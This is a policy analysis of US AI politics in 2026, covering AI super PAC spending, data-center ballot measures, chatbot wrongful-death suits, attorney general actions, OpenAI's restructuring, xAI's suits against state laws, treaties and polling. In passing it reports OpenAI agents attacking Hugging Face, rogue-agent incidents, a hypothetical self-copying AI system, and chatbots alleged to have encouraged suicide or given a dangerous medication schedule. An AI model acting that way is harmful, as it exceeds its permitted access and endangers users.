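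The network would show its independence most clearly in a dispute with Anthropic, possibly over the company's leaked draft bill. If the network spent money defending legislators who opposed that draft, it would be hard to dismiss as Anthropic's instrument.

### The general election

Leading the Future was much more cautious in the fall. Stan reports that it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge reports that by late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge thinks the public's growing dislike of data centers drove the super PACs away from those races. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

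The main exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two super PACs in the Leading the Future network supported the Republican, Darline Graham. Stan puts their spending at $4.8 million, and Citation Needed later put it at $5.2 million. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but the Republicans it backed also did badly. It spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a primary in Alabama, but he lost the general election to the Democratic incumbent even though the district had been redrawn to favor Republicans. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. Public First did better in Colorado, where it spent about $600,000 against Republican Representative Gabe Evans, who lost to Democrat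 Manny Rutinel.

Reports of the industry's defeat often mention a much larger sum. The $250 million in the title of White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, combines the two industries' money, and about $170 million of it came from cryptocurrency. By the morning after the election, news organizations had called twelve of the competitive races. Crypto and AI super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side in nine of them, but $64 million of this was crypto money spent in Ohio to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. AI groups lost most of their competitive races, but White's figures for the individual races put AI spending on the losing side at only about $7 million, including what Public First spent on Marques.

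### Why win rates mislead

Super PACs like to publish the share of their candidates who won. The clearest example in White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) is Fairshake, which claimed victory in 86 of its 93 races, or about 92 percent. White counts 92 races and separates those in which Fairshake's candidate was the favorite from those that either side could have won.

| Type of race | Won | Total | Win rate |
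|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| All | 84 | 92 | 91% |

Fairshake's side won only slightly more than half of the competitive races. Adding 74 near-certain winners raised its overall win rate by 35 points without changing the result of any election. A group could get an even higher rate by sending a small check to every incumbent in a safe seat. The win rate also counts a $10,000 check the same as the campaign against Brown. White found that about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent had gone to candidates who lost.

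White, in *Election results*, counts a general election race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up before the vote or said it only leaned toward one party. Forecasters can be wrong, but if competitive races aren't separated from the rest, a group's win rate mostly measures how good it is at picking favorites.

The same caution applies to Leading the Future, which also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. That spending may still have gained the group access to politicians, since a member of Congress who would have won anyway may remember who helped and take the group's calls when a bill on state AI laws comes up. But the number of winners it supported is not evidence of that access.

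A win is also weak evidence of voters' views on AI if they heard nothing about AI during the campaign. The Texas Tribune (2026) found AI super PACs in Texas running advertisements that did not mention the technology. If a candidate wins after a month of advertisements about, say, border security, the group that paid for them gains an ally in Congress but does not learn what voters think of AI regulation.

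The industry's reputation for winning matters because politicians respond to it. White argues that much of the crypto super PACs' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them, which should now be weaker. If AI companies have less "electoral leverage," as Dai calls it, than politicians assumed in 2025, any limit on AI becomes easier to adopt, including one that other governments have agreed to. Foreign governments can do little to reduce that leverage, because federal law bars foreign nationals from spending money on American candidates' elections.

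### A national swing toward the Democrats

Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. They also took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada, according to *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026).

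When one party gains almost everywhere, it is hard to say what any one issue or donor contributed. Graham lost in South Carolina after Leading the Future spent about $5 million on her. But the Republican in Kansas also lost, and AI groups had spent only $81,000 there. So did the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, where White lists crypto money but none from AI groups. Graham might well have lost even if Andrews had never mentioned data centers. She might also have lost by more without the advertisements.

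Kovacevich cited the swing to argue that the election was not a vote against technology. *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Let’s not confuse an anti-Trump wave with an anti-tech mandate." He added that Democratic candidates for governor who opposed data center bans had won more often than those who supported them. His trade group has received money from Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple, but his warning about the swing is sound.

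His comparison of governors, like Fairshake's win rate, is less convincing because it doesn't account for how likely each candidate already was to win. A Democrat in a safely Democratic state could oppose a ban and still win easily, whereas Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium on data centers, beat a sitting Republican governor in Texas. To learn whether the issue helped or hurt, one would have to compare candidates who started with similar chances.

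Landymore replies to Kovacevich partly with exit polls. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Campaigns evidently thought the subject would help them. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*. But the poll doesn't show that the issue changed votes, because a voter can call several issues a major factor, and someone who was always going to vote Democratic could sincerely give this answer. The poll also combines AI with data centers, so it can't separate fear of the technology from annoyance at a local data center.

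### Data centers on the ballot

Local ballot measures are better evidence because voters decide a question about data centers without a party or candidate attached. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 such measures and sided against data centers in 40. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven.

Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and five others banned all data centers. A Wisconsin measure requires voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. Some measures, including several in Illinois, were only advisory. Of the measures covered, voters rejected only one, a proposal in Harwood, North Dakota, for an extra review of industrial projects.

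Voters in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project. Local politicians considering similar projects elsewhere will probably find this more alarming than an opinion poll.

Opposition to data centers seems broad. In NBC's exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new one in their community. The 41 measures are not a representative sample of the country, because a question is more likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, treats hostility to data centers as the clearest message of the election, which seems right, at least for the local votes.

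Whether this helps AI safety is much less clear. The voters Trapnell describes worried about water, electricity, noise and land use. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds a wish for local control, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution. None of these accounts gives catastrophic risk as a main reason for voters' opposition. A person can vote against a data center because of her electric bill and have no opinion on whether AI might help someone build a biological weapon.

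One reply is that the motive may not matter if the effect is to slow AI down. Companies need enormous data centers to train and run their most capable models, and Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict them hold about 45 percent of the country's planned capacity. In Texas, Hinojosa wants her moratorium to last until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Delays on that scale could give legislators more time to write safety rules. But they would hold up harmless uses of AI along with dangerous ones, and companies could build in other states or abroad. A construction ban also does not require developers to test their models or report incidents.

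Advocates can also reply that allies with other concerns have helped them before, as Senator Blackburn did in 2025. A member of Congress who won by attacking data centers owes little to the AI industry and may be willing to vote for audits or emergency shutdown powers. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the revolt against data centers "the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake".

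Such an alliance may not last, because companies can address most of the local complaints without changing the models they train. Meta could offer to pay for its own power plant, recycle its cooling water and move the site farther from people's homes, which might satisfy many voters in a place like Piqua.

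## Courts: lawsuits, attorneys general and the force of treaties

Parents who blame a chatbot for their child's death can sue its maker without first persuading a governor, a committee chair or a majority of voters. Critics of AI companies have also worked through state attorneys general to win conditions that legislatures had refused them. But AI companies have sued too, to challenge state AI laws. Judges decide only disputes that someone is entitled to bring, and the rules about who may sue work much better for some AI dangers than for others.

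### Past harm and feared catastrophe

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing. The Supreme Court listed the conditions in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The plaintiff must have a concrete, personal injury that has already happened or is about to happen. The defendant must have caused it, and a court must be able to remedy it.

The death of a child meets the first condition, but a feared catastrophe usually does not. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their calls to people abroad. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they could not sue because the harm they feared was not "certainly impending". Suppose a nurse sued an AI company because its next model might help a terrorist make a virus. She could not show that the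 attack would happen or that she would be among the victims, and she shares the danger with everyone else in the country. A judge would probably dismiss her case and leave the matter to Congress.

Survivors of a catastrophe would have standing to sue, but a lawsuit would do them little good because no company could pay for a million deaths. The threat of damages also gives a company too little reason to avoid a disaster on that scale, since it cannot lose more than it owns.

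Companies that object to a safety law can usually establish standing to sue before anyone enforces it, because they must spend money to comply by a certain date and face a penalty if they don't. Standing rules therefore favor people who want to stop a regulation over people who fear what will happen without one.

State courts are often more open to lawsuits than federal courts because they do not have to follow the federal rules on standing. State consumer protection laws also generally let attorneys general sue over deceptive claims without having to show that a particular person was harmed. Most of the recent suits over harm from chatbots are in state courts.

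### Deaths linked to chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google in federal court. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product, but only where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction helps other plaintiffs because it lets a jury consider whether a safer design was available, as in a case about a defective car.

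The case produced no final ruling on either question. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, without publishing the terms. By then Character.AI had stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. No appeals court reviewed Conway's decision, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

Adam Raine, who was 16, killed himself in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. In the case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that he misused the product. The company introduced parental controls about a month after the parents sued.

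Many other families have sued since then. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that brings such cases, announced three new suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The claims now go beyond suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy blame her death on a schedule ChatGPT gave her for reducing her medication. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California's courts have combined many of the Tech Justice Law cases into one proceeding. No suit against OpenAI over a death seems to have reached a jury verdict by early December 2026.

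State attorneys general have followed the families into court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and other customers that its products were safe when they were harmful. Many of the claims resemble those that Meta settled with states in August over teenagers' use of social media.

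These complaints also touch on the dangers that concern AI safety advocates. They cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. To win on deception, a state has to prove that OpenAI misled people about its products, which is much easier to do with internal emails and test results than proving that a catastrophe is near.

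Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, so President Trump's dislike of AI regulation has not deterred them. Congress is also unlikely to stop such suits, because both the 2025 moratorium and the FRONTIER Act exempted laws that apply to every kind of business.

So far the suits seem to have changed products for teenagers more than how companies handle catastrophic risk. An AI company can respond to a suit over a suicide by adding parental controls without making its next model any worse at hacking. Iowa's count could have a broader effect if a judge lets it go to trial, because OpenAI would then have to publicly defend how it tests agents.

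### The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

Critics of OpenAI have also used the much older law on the supervision of charities. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity. It later created a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control, and in December 2024 it announced a plan that would have ended that control. Critics feared that investors would then push the company to put profit ahead of safety.

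Members of the public generally cannot sue to enforce a charity's purpose. That is the job of state attorneys general, in this case Rob Bonta of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated. In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees, law professors and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton asked both officials to stop the plan, in an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*. A coalition of California nonprofits, more concerned with what would happen to the charity's money, also pressed Bonta to act.

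In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and credited its discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general's offices. That October, Bonta and Jennings allowed a revised restructuring on several conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not its shareholders' profits.
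- The foundation's safety committee can order precautions, including a halt to the release of a model.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The power to halt a release resembles the ban that Governor Hochul removed from New York's RAISE Act two months later, and advocates got it without passing a bill. But a committee of OpenAI's own foundation holds that power, the foundation's board overlaps heavily with the company's, and neither state reviews the models itself. Unlike a statute, the conditions also cannot extend to other companies. Google, Anthropic and xAI are not controlled by a charity, so an attorney general has no similar power over them.

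The effect of the open letters is hard to judge. Jennings was already reviewing the restructuring in 2024, and both officials had a duty to protect a charity with assets worth many billions of dollars. In September 2025 they also wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to ChatGPT, including that of a young Californian, so the families of those who died may also have influenced the outcome. The open letters did give the attorneys general public support and arguments from former OpenAI employees.

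### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk tried to stop the same restructuring in court. He had co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so he could claim a personal stake that most critics lacked. He filed *Musk v. Altman* in federal court in August 2024, accusing the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to make money. By then he also owned a competitor, xAI, which made his motives easy to attack.

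Outsiders could take part only by filing amicus briefs, which give the judge the views of people who are not parties to the case. Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047, filed one in December 2024 supporting a halt to the restructuring. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers later refused to halt it before a trial. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed another brief, arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had cited that control to recruit staff.

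The trial ended on May 18, 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed his claims.

The jury never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. It answered only the questions about the deadline on its verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Musk announced an appeal, though the judge suggested he would have difficulty winning it. It is therefore still unclear whether a donor can legally hold an AI company to its founding promises. The outsiders' briefs made no visible difference because they addressed OpenAI's mission, while the case was decided on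 the deadline.

Bonta and Jennings, who had legal authority over OpenAI's charitable assets, got more from the company by negotiating than Musk got from almost two years of federal litigation. This is somewhat encouraging for advocates without Musk's wealth, but only where an official has similar authority over a company and is willing to use it.

### AI companies against state laws

Musk's own company was meanwhile suing states over their AI laws. Its first target in 2026 was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which had little to do with catastrophic risk. The act would have required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending.

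On April 9, 2026, xAI asked a federal court to block the Colorado AI Act. The complaint makes six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI argued that the law's rules on discrimination would violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to rework their models' answers to suit the state's views. It also argued that the law burdened trade between states.

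The Justice Department asked to join the lawsuit on xAI's side on April 24. This was the federal government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law since Trump's executive order of December 2025. The same day, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed with xAI to ask for a pause in enforcement, and the court granted one three days later.

The magistrate judge approved an arrangement that both sides wanted and did not rule on any of xAI's constitutional arguments. Chung (2026), in *Minute Order*, gave xAI until 28 days after Colorado finishes writing its rules to request an injunction. Weiser may not investigate or penalize any violation that occurs before the court rules on that request, or in the 14 days afterward. A commentary published by the free-market Washington Legal Foundation overstates the result when it calls the order the first win for the Justice Department's AI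 task force and says that the court "fully blocked" enforcement.

Colorado's legislators then replaced the law before the state had put it into practice, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on May 14. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), companies no longer have to run a risk management program, assess their systems' impact every year or report their own problems to the state. They must notify customers when they use AI, and let people who receive an unfavorable decision correct errors and ask for human review. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

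The suit was probably not the main reason Colorado rewrote its AI act. Legislators had already postponed the act once, from February to June 2026, and were working on amendments when xAI sued. Polis was not a strong defender of the law either. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from a privacy group that opposed the rewrite, notes that he had supported the ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, which Weiser opposed. According to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, the request for a pause cited the efforts to amend the law. The suit may have made legislators act faster and made them more willing to drop the rules that xAI had challenged.

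Colorado's new law may also be slow to take effect in practice. The court's order applies to any replacement passed in the same session, and the state was still revising its draft rules in late October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve more months before companies have to follow the rules. If xAI requests an injunction once the rules are final, Weiser's successor may have to wait well into 2027 to enforce the law. But EPIC thinks the rewrite of the law may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot.

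Minnesota has had a similar experience with a much more popular law. In May 2026 it banned AI tools that create realistic nude images of identifiable people, with no votes against in the state Senate and only one in the House. xAI sued in late July, calling the ban an overbroad restriction on speech. A federal judge refused to block it, mainly because the company had waited almost three months after the bill became law, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that an appeals court paused the ban on October 2 in a single sentence with no explanation.

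A third xAI suit matters more for AI safety because it concerns disclosure. xAI also wants to block a California law that requires AI companies to reveal what kinds of data they used to train their models. A district court refused to block it, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes the state's defense of that decision on appeal. SB 53, the law that advocates accepted after Newsom's veto, also mostly requires companies to publish information, so a win for California should make it harder to attack, while a win for xAI could put even this mild law at risk.

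Opponents of state AI laws also face obstacles. WLF points out that each lawsuit can tackle only one law, that the challenger has to prove the law is unconstitutional, and that the Justice Department relied on xAI to bring the Colorado case. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal consumer law would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But companies and the federal government can gain a good deal without a final ruling, because a pause delays the law and legislators elsewhere may write a weaker bill to avoid the expense of defending a strong one.

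### What a treaty could do in an American court

An international red line could in principle help advocates in court, because the Constitution ranks ratified treaties alongside federal statutes and above state law. But as the Supreme Court explained in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), judges will not enforce many treaties unless Congress has also passed a statute.

José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had never told him he could ask Mexico's consulate for help, a right under a treaty the United States had ratified. Mexico took his case and about fifty others to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2004 that American courts had to review them. President George W. Bush told the state courts to comply, but Texas refused.

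The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Texas. It accepted that the United States had an international obligation to carry out the ruling, but held that the treaties were not "self-executing", meaning that American judges could not apply them as law without an act of Congress. Nor could the president make them enforceable on his own. Congress did not pass a statute in time, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

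This campaign had almost everything that Keck and Sikkink's boomerang model requires. A foreign government took up the cause, the world's highest court ruled in its favor, and the American president asked for compliance. It still failed in Texas. The ruling had some effect in Oklahoma, where the governor cited it in 2004 when he spared another Mexican prisoner, Osbaldo Torres. The governor had the power to grant clemency and was willing to use it, so the ruling could influence his decision without a judge enforcing it.

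An AI treaty would probably meet the same obstacle. Suppose the United States ratified a treaty banning AI systems that copy themselves without permission, and an American company built one. The treaty would most likely require each government to prohibit such systems, and the Senate often declares that the treaties it approves are not self-executing. Unless Congress had passed a statute to implement the treaty, a citizen who sued the company under it would almost certainly lose.

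The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a red line can become enforceable. The Senate approved it in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, and in 1998 Congress made it a federal crime for anyone to develop or possess a chemical weapon. American prosecutors bring charges under the statute. A similar AI law would need its own definitions and penalties, and someone to enforce it.

A treaty can also widen what Congress may regulate. Early in the twentieth century, two federal judges struck down a law protecting migratory birds because they thought the subject belonged to the states. The United States then signed a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the birds, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) the Supreme Court upheld that law.

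A treaty would help AI safety advocates less than it helped protect birds, because Congress could regulate frontier developers without one. Since the 1930s the Supreme Court has given Congress very broad power over interstate commerce, and a company that sells a model to customers in every state is plainly engaged in it. A treaty also wouldn't defeat xAI's free speech arguments, because the Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot override constitutional rights.

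Ratification is the larger problem. It takes two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 opponents can block a treaty if everyone votes. In 2012 a convention on the rights of people with disabilities failed with 61 votes in favor and 38 against, even though it was modeled largely on an existing American law. Advocates with 67 votes for an AI treaty would have more than the 60 they need to pass an ordinary statute in the Senate. The treaty would be worth the extra effort mainly because it would assure them that China and other rivals had accepted the same limit, which an American statute cannot do.

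A president can avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement with other governments, but such an agreement could override state laws rather than strengthen them. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. President Bill Clinton had agreed with Germany to handle such claims through a voluntary fund, and the Court decided that California's law interfered with the president's foreign policy. An administration that disliked SB 53 could sign a weak international agreement on AI and then argue that California's stricter disclosure rules undermined it. That argument might well fail, since the Court relied partly on the president's long-recognized role in settling claims from wars.

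### Declarations without legal force

Most international statements about AI, including the promises companies made in Seoul, are political declarations. They create no legal duty, so courts cannot enforce them, no matter how many governments sign.

A declaration could still persuade a judge deciding a case under American law. The Supreme Court has occasionally used foreign opinion this way. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the Court ended the death penalty for crimes committed by minors and noted that almost no other country still allowed it, but treated this as confirmation of a decision it had reached on other grounds. Chief Justice John Roberts criticized this use of foreign opinion at his confirmation hearing that year, and the present Court is more conservative than the one that decided *Roper*.

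It is also hard to think of an AI case in which such support would change the result. If a company argued that a state's ban on a dangerous system was arbitrary, the state would normally win without foreign help, because courts uphold business regulations that have any plausible reason behind them. A law that restricts speech is much harder to defend. Agreement among ninety governments might help to show that the danger is serious, but the state would also have to show that its law restricts no more speech than it needs to, and a declaration would be little help with that.

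A company's own promise could be more useful in court. If OpenAI told customers that it observed an international red line and then secretly crossed it, a state attorney general could sue for deception under the kind of consumer protection law states are already using against the company. The declaration would supply the wording of the promise, and state law would penalize the company for breaking it. A company could avoid this risk by not mentioning the red line to its customers.

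## Public opinion: what polls show and whether international law changes it

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want its developers to meet safety standards. Advocates use polls to show politicians that a safety law would be popular, or that blocking one could lose them votes. But few people choose a candidate because of AI. An international red line might help advocates if voters turn against policies that break international law. Researchers have tested whether voters do this in experiments on torture, trade, prisons and refugees.

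### Polls as a lobbying tool

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) exists largely to run polls and show them to politicians. According to its September 2024 press release, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, AIPI uses polling to build relationships with lawmakers and wants to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It also wants to "gauge and shape" public opinion, which is a good reason to read its questions carefully.

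AIPI often asks about a particular bill while legislators are considering it. In a poll on three AI chip bills, AIPI reported that likely voters favored one, the AI OVERWATCH Act, by 66 to 13 percent. It also polls where members of Congress feel most at risk of losing their seats. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports AIPI's January 2026 survey of voters in competitive House and Senate races. In the Senate battlegrounds, 55 percent were more concerned about AI's risks and 19 percent more excited about its potential growth. An allied lobbyist presented the results as a message from voters that "we need AI legislation now".

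Other groups have aimed polls at individual politicians. On June 4, 2026, the day Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft bill to preempt state AI laws, the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, published surveys of the two representatives' districts. *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported wide majorities against the plan in both districts, though its title suggests the exercise was not neutral. The sponsors later narrowed the bill, but state legislators had also complained, so the polls were at most one reason for the change.

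In the 2025 fight over the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, tried to make the whole budget bill containing it look politically risky. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports the group's survey of 1,022 voters. Fifty-nine percent opposed the moratorium, and Republicans opposed it by 50 to 31 percent. Fifty-two percent of voters said the moratorium made them less likely to support the budget bill. That figure probably overstates the danger to Republican senators, because people readily tell pollsters that a provision they dislike makes them less likely to support a bill, even if they already opposed the bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, but governors and attorneys general had given it stronger reasons to do so than the poll did.

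Pollsters sometimes tell politicians that voters will reward them for supporting a bill. While the RAISE Act was pending in New York, Matthew Shelter told legislators in *84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act; Hochul’s Approval Surges* that voters overwhelmingly wanted the bill and that "they’ll be rewarded for it". Assembly Democrats had some reason to trust him because he had long worked for their campaign committee. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul then removed its ban on dangerous releases, apparently without fearing a backlash from the 84 percent who supported the bill.

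Some legislators cite polls to explain their decisions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member, told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that protection from AI was "polling at astronomical rates", "so we’re going to do it". She was already pushing four AI bills that year, so polls probably gave her an argument for persuading colleagues more than a reason to start.

### Six polls on one California bill

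Both advocates and opponents of SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, used polls in 2024. Most of the figures below come from The American Prospect, a liberal magazine that compared the polls just before the final votes in the legislature.

| When | Who ran or promoted the poll | Support for SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| May | The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill | 77% |
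| July | AIPI | 59% |
| Early August | AIPI | 65% |
| August 9–12 | California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent | 28% |
| Late August | AIPI | 70% |
| September 13–14 | AIPI, with a critic of the bill | 62% |

The Chamber's result is so low because of what respondents read first, not because Californians changed their minds this quickly. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) contains the full questionnaire, which 1,005 likely voters answered online. They first read that AI could bring up to 11 million new jobs to the state, then that SB 1047 could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following the orders of "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. They read no argument in favor of the bill.

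The description was also misleading. As The American Prospect pointed out, SB 1047 covered only developers that spent more than $100 million training a model, which was more than the estimated cost of any model known at the time. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Even after reading the description, only 46 percent of respondents opposed the bill. The Chamber still got what it wanted from the poll, because Politico's California newsletter reported the result while legislators were preparing to vote.

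AIPI's questions were fairer, but they still favored its own side. Its late August question described a bill that would require safety tests and make developers liable if a model caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". Few people would defend a developer in that position. AIPI (2024) had presented both sides' arguments in July, including the opponents' complaint that the bill would create needless red tape. In that poll, 59 percent supported the bill, 20 percent opposed it and 22 percent were not sure.

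AIPI also used a poll in the debate over the bill's details. When Anthropic asked for changes, AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reported that 65 percent supported the bill as written. Wiener made many of the changes anyway, because he needed legislators' votes and the governor's signature.

The September poll deserves the most trust, because AIPI wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher who was skeptical of regulating AI. After 1,018 likely voters were given the case for and against the bill, 62 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it. Among Republicans, 53 percent supported it.

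The same survey suggests that this support was soft. When respondents read more of each side's arguments, 54 percent agreed with supporters and 28 percent with opponents. When they read lists of who was on each side, with Elon Musk and the researcher Geoffrey Hinton for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, 48 percent sided with supporters and 33 percent with opponents. Among the same people, the lead fell from 37 points on the first question to 15 on the last. Some of that drop is natural because the three questions differed, but people with firm views on SB 1047 would probably have given the same answer each time.

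The two camps also got opposite answers about who should regulate AI. In the Chamber's poll, 51 percent thought the federal government could do it best and 25 percent preferred the states. In AIPI's, 47 percent wanted California to lead if Congress did not act, and 34 percent wanted to leave it to the federal government. Both results could be accurate, since a person may prefer a national law and still want a state one while Congress does nothing.

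Newsom vetoed the bill two weeks after the September poll. The weakness in AIPI's strategy was that voters cared less about AI than about other issues, which AIPI had acknowledged in its press release.

### What independent polls find

Pollsters with no stake in a bill also find that Americans are worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted on September 24–28, 2026, by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, 8 percent said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said too fast.

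Pew asked a similar question in February, and 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 percent did. Only 19 percent said the pace was about right and 2 percent said it was too slow. The worried share was almost the same in both surveys, so offering a way out seems to have drawn people mainly from the other answers. (The surveys were seven months apart, and the rogue-agent incidents happened in between, so the comparison is rough.)

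Republicans may have become a little less worried during 2026. In late May, a poll for The Economist by YouGov (2026) found that 66 percent of them thought AI was advancing too quickly. In September, AP-NORC found that 54 percent did. By then President Trump had called talk of a slowdown a conspiracy, and some of his supporters may have adopted his view. But the two pollsters recruit respondents differently, and two polls aren't enough to establish that opinion changed.

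Another poll that September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 38 percent of adults nationwide were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Respondents also supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slowed development, by 86 to 9 percent. That question is unusually useful because it includes a tradeoff. But when asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents.

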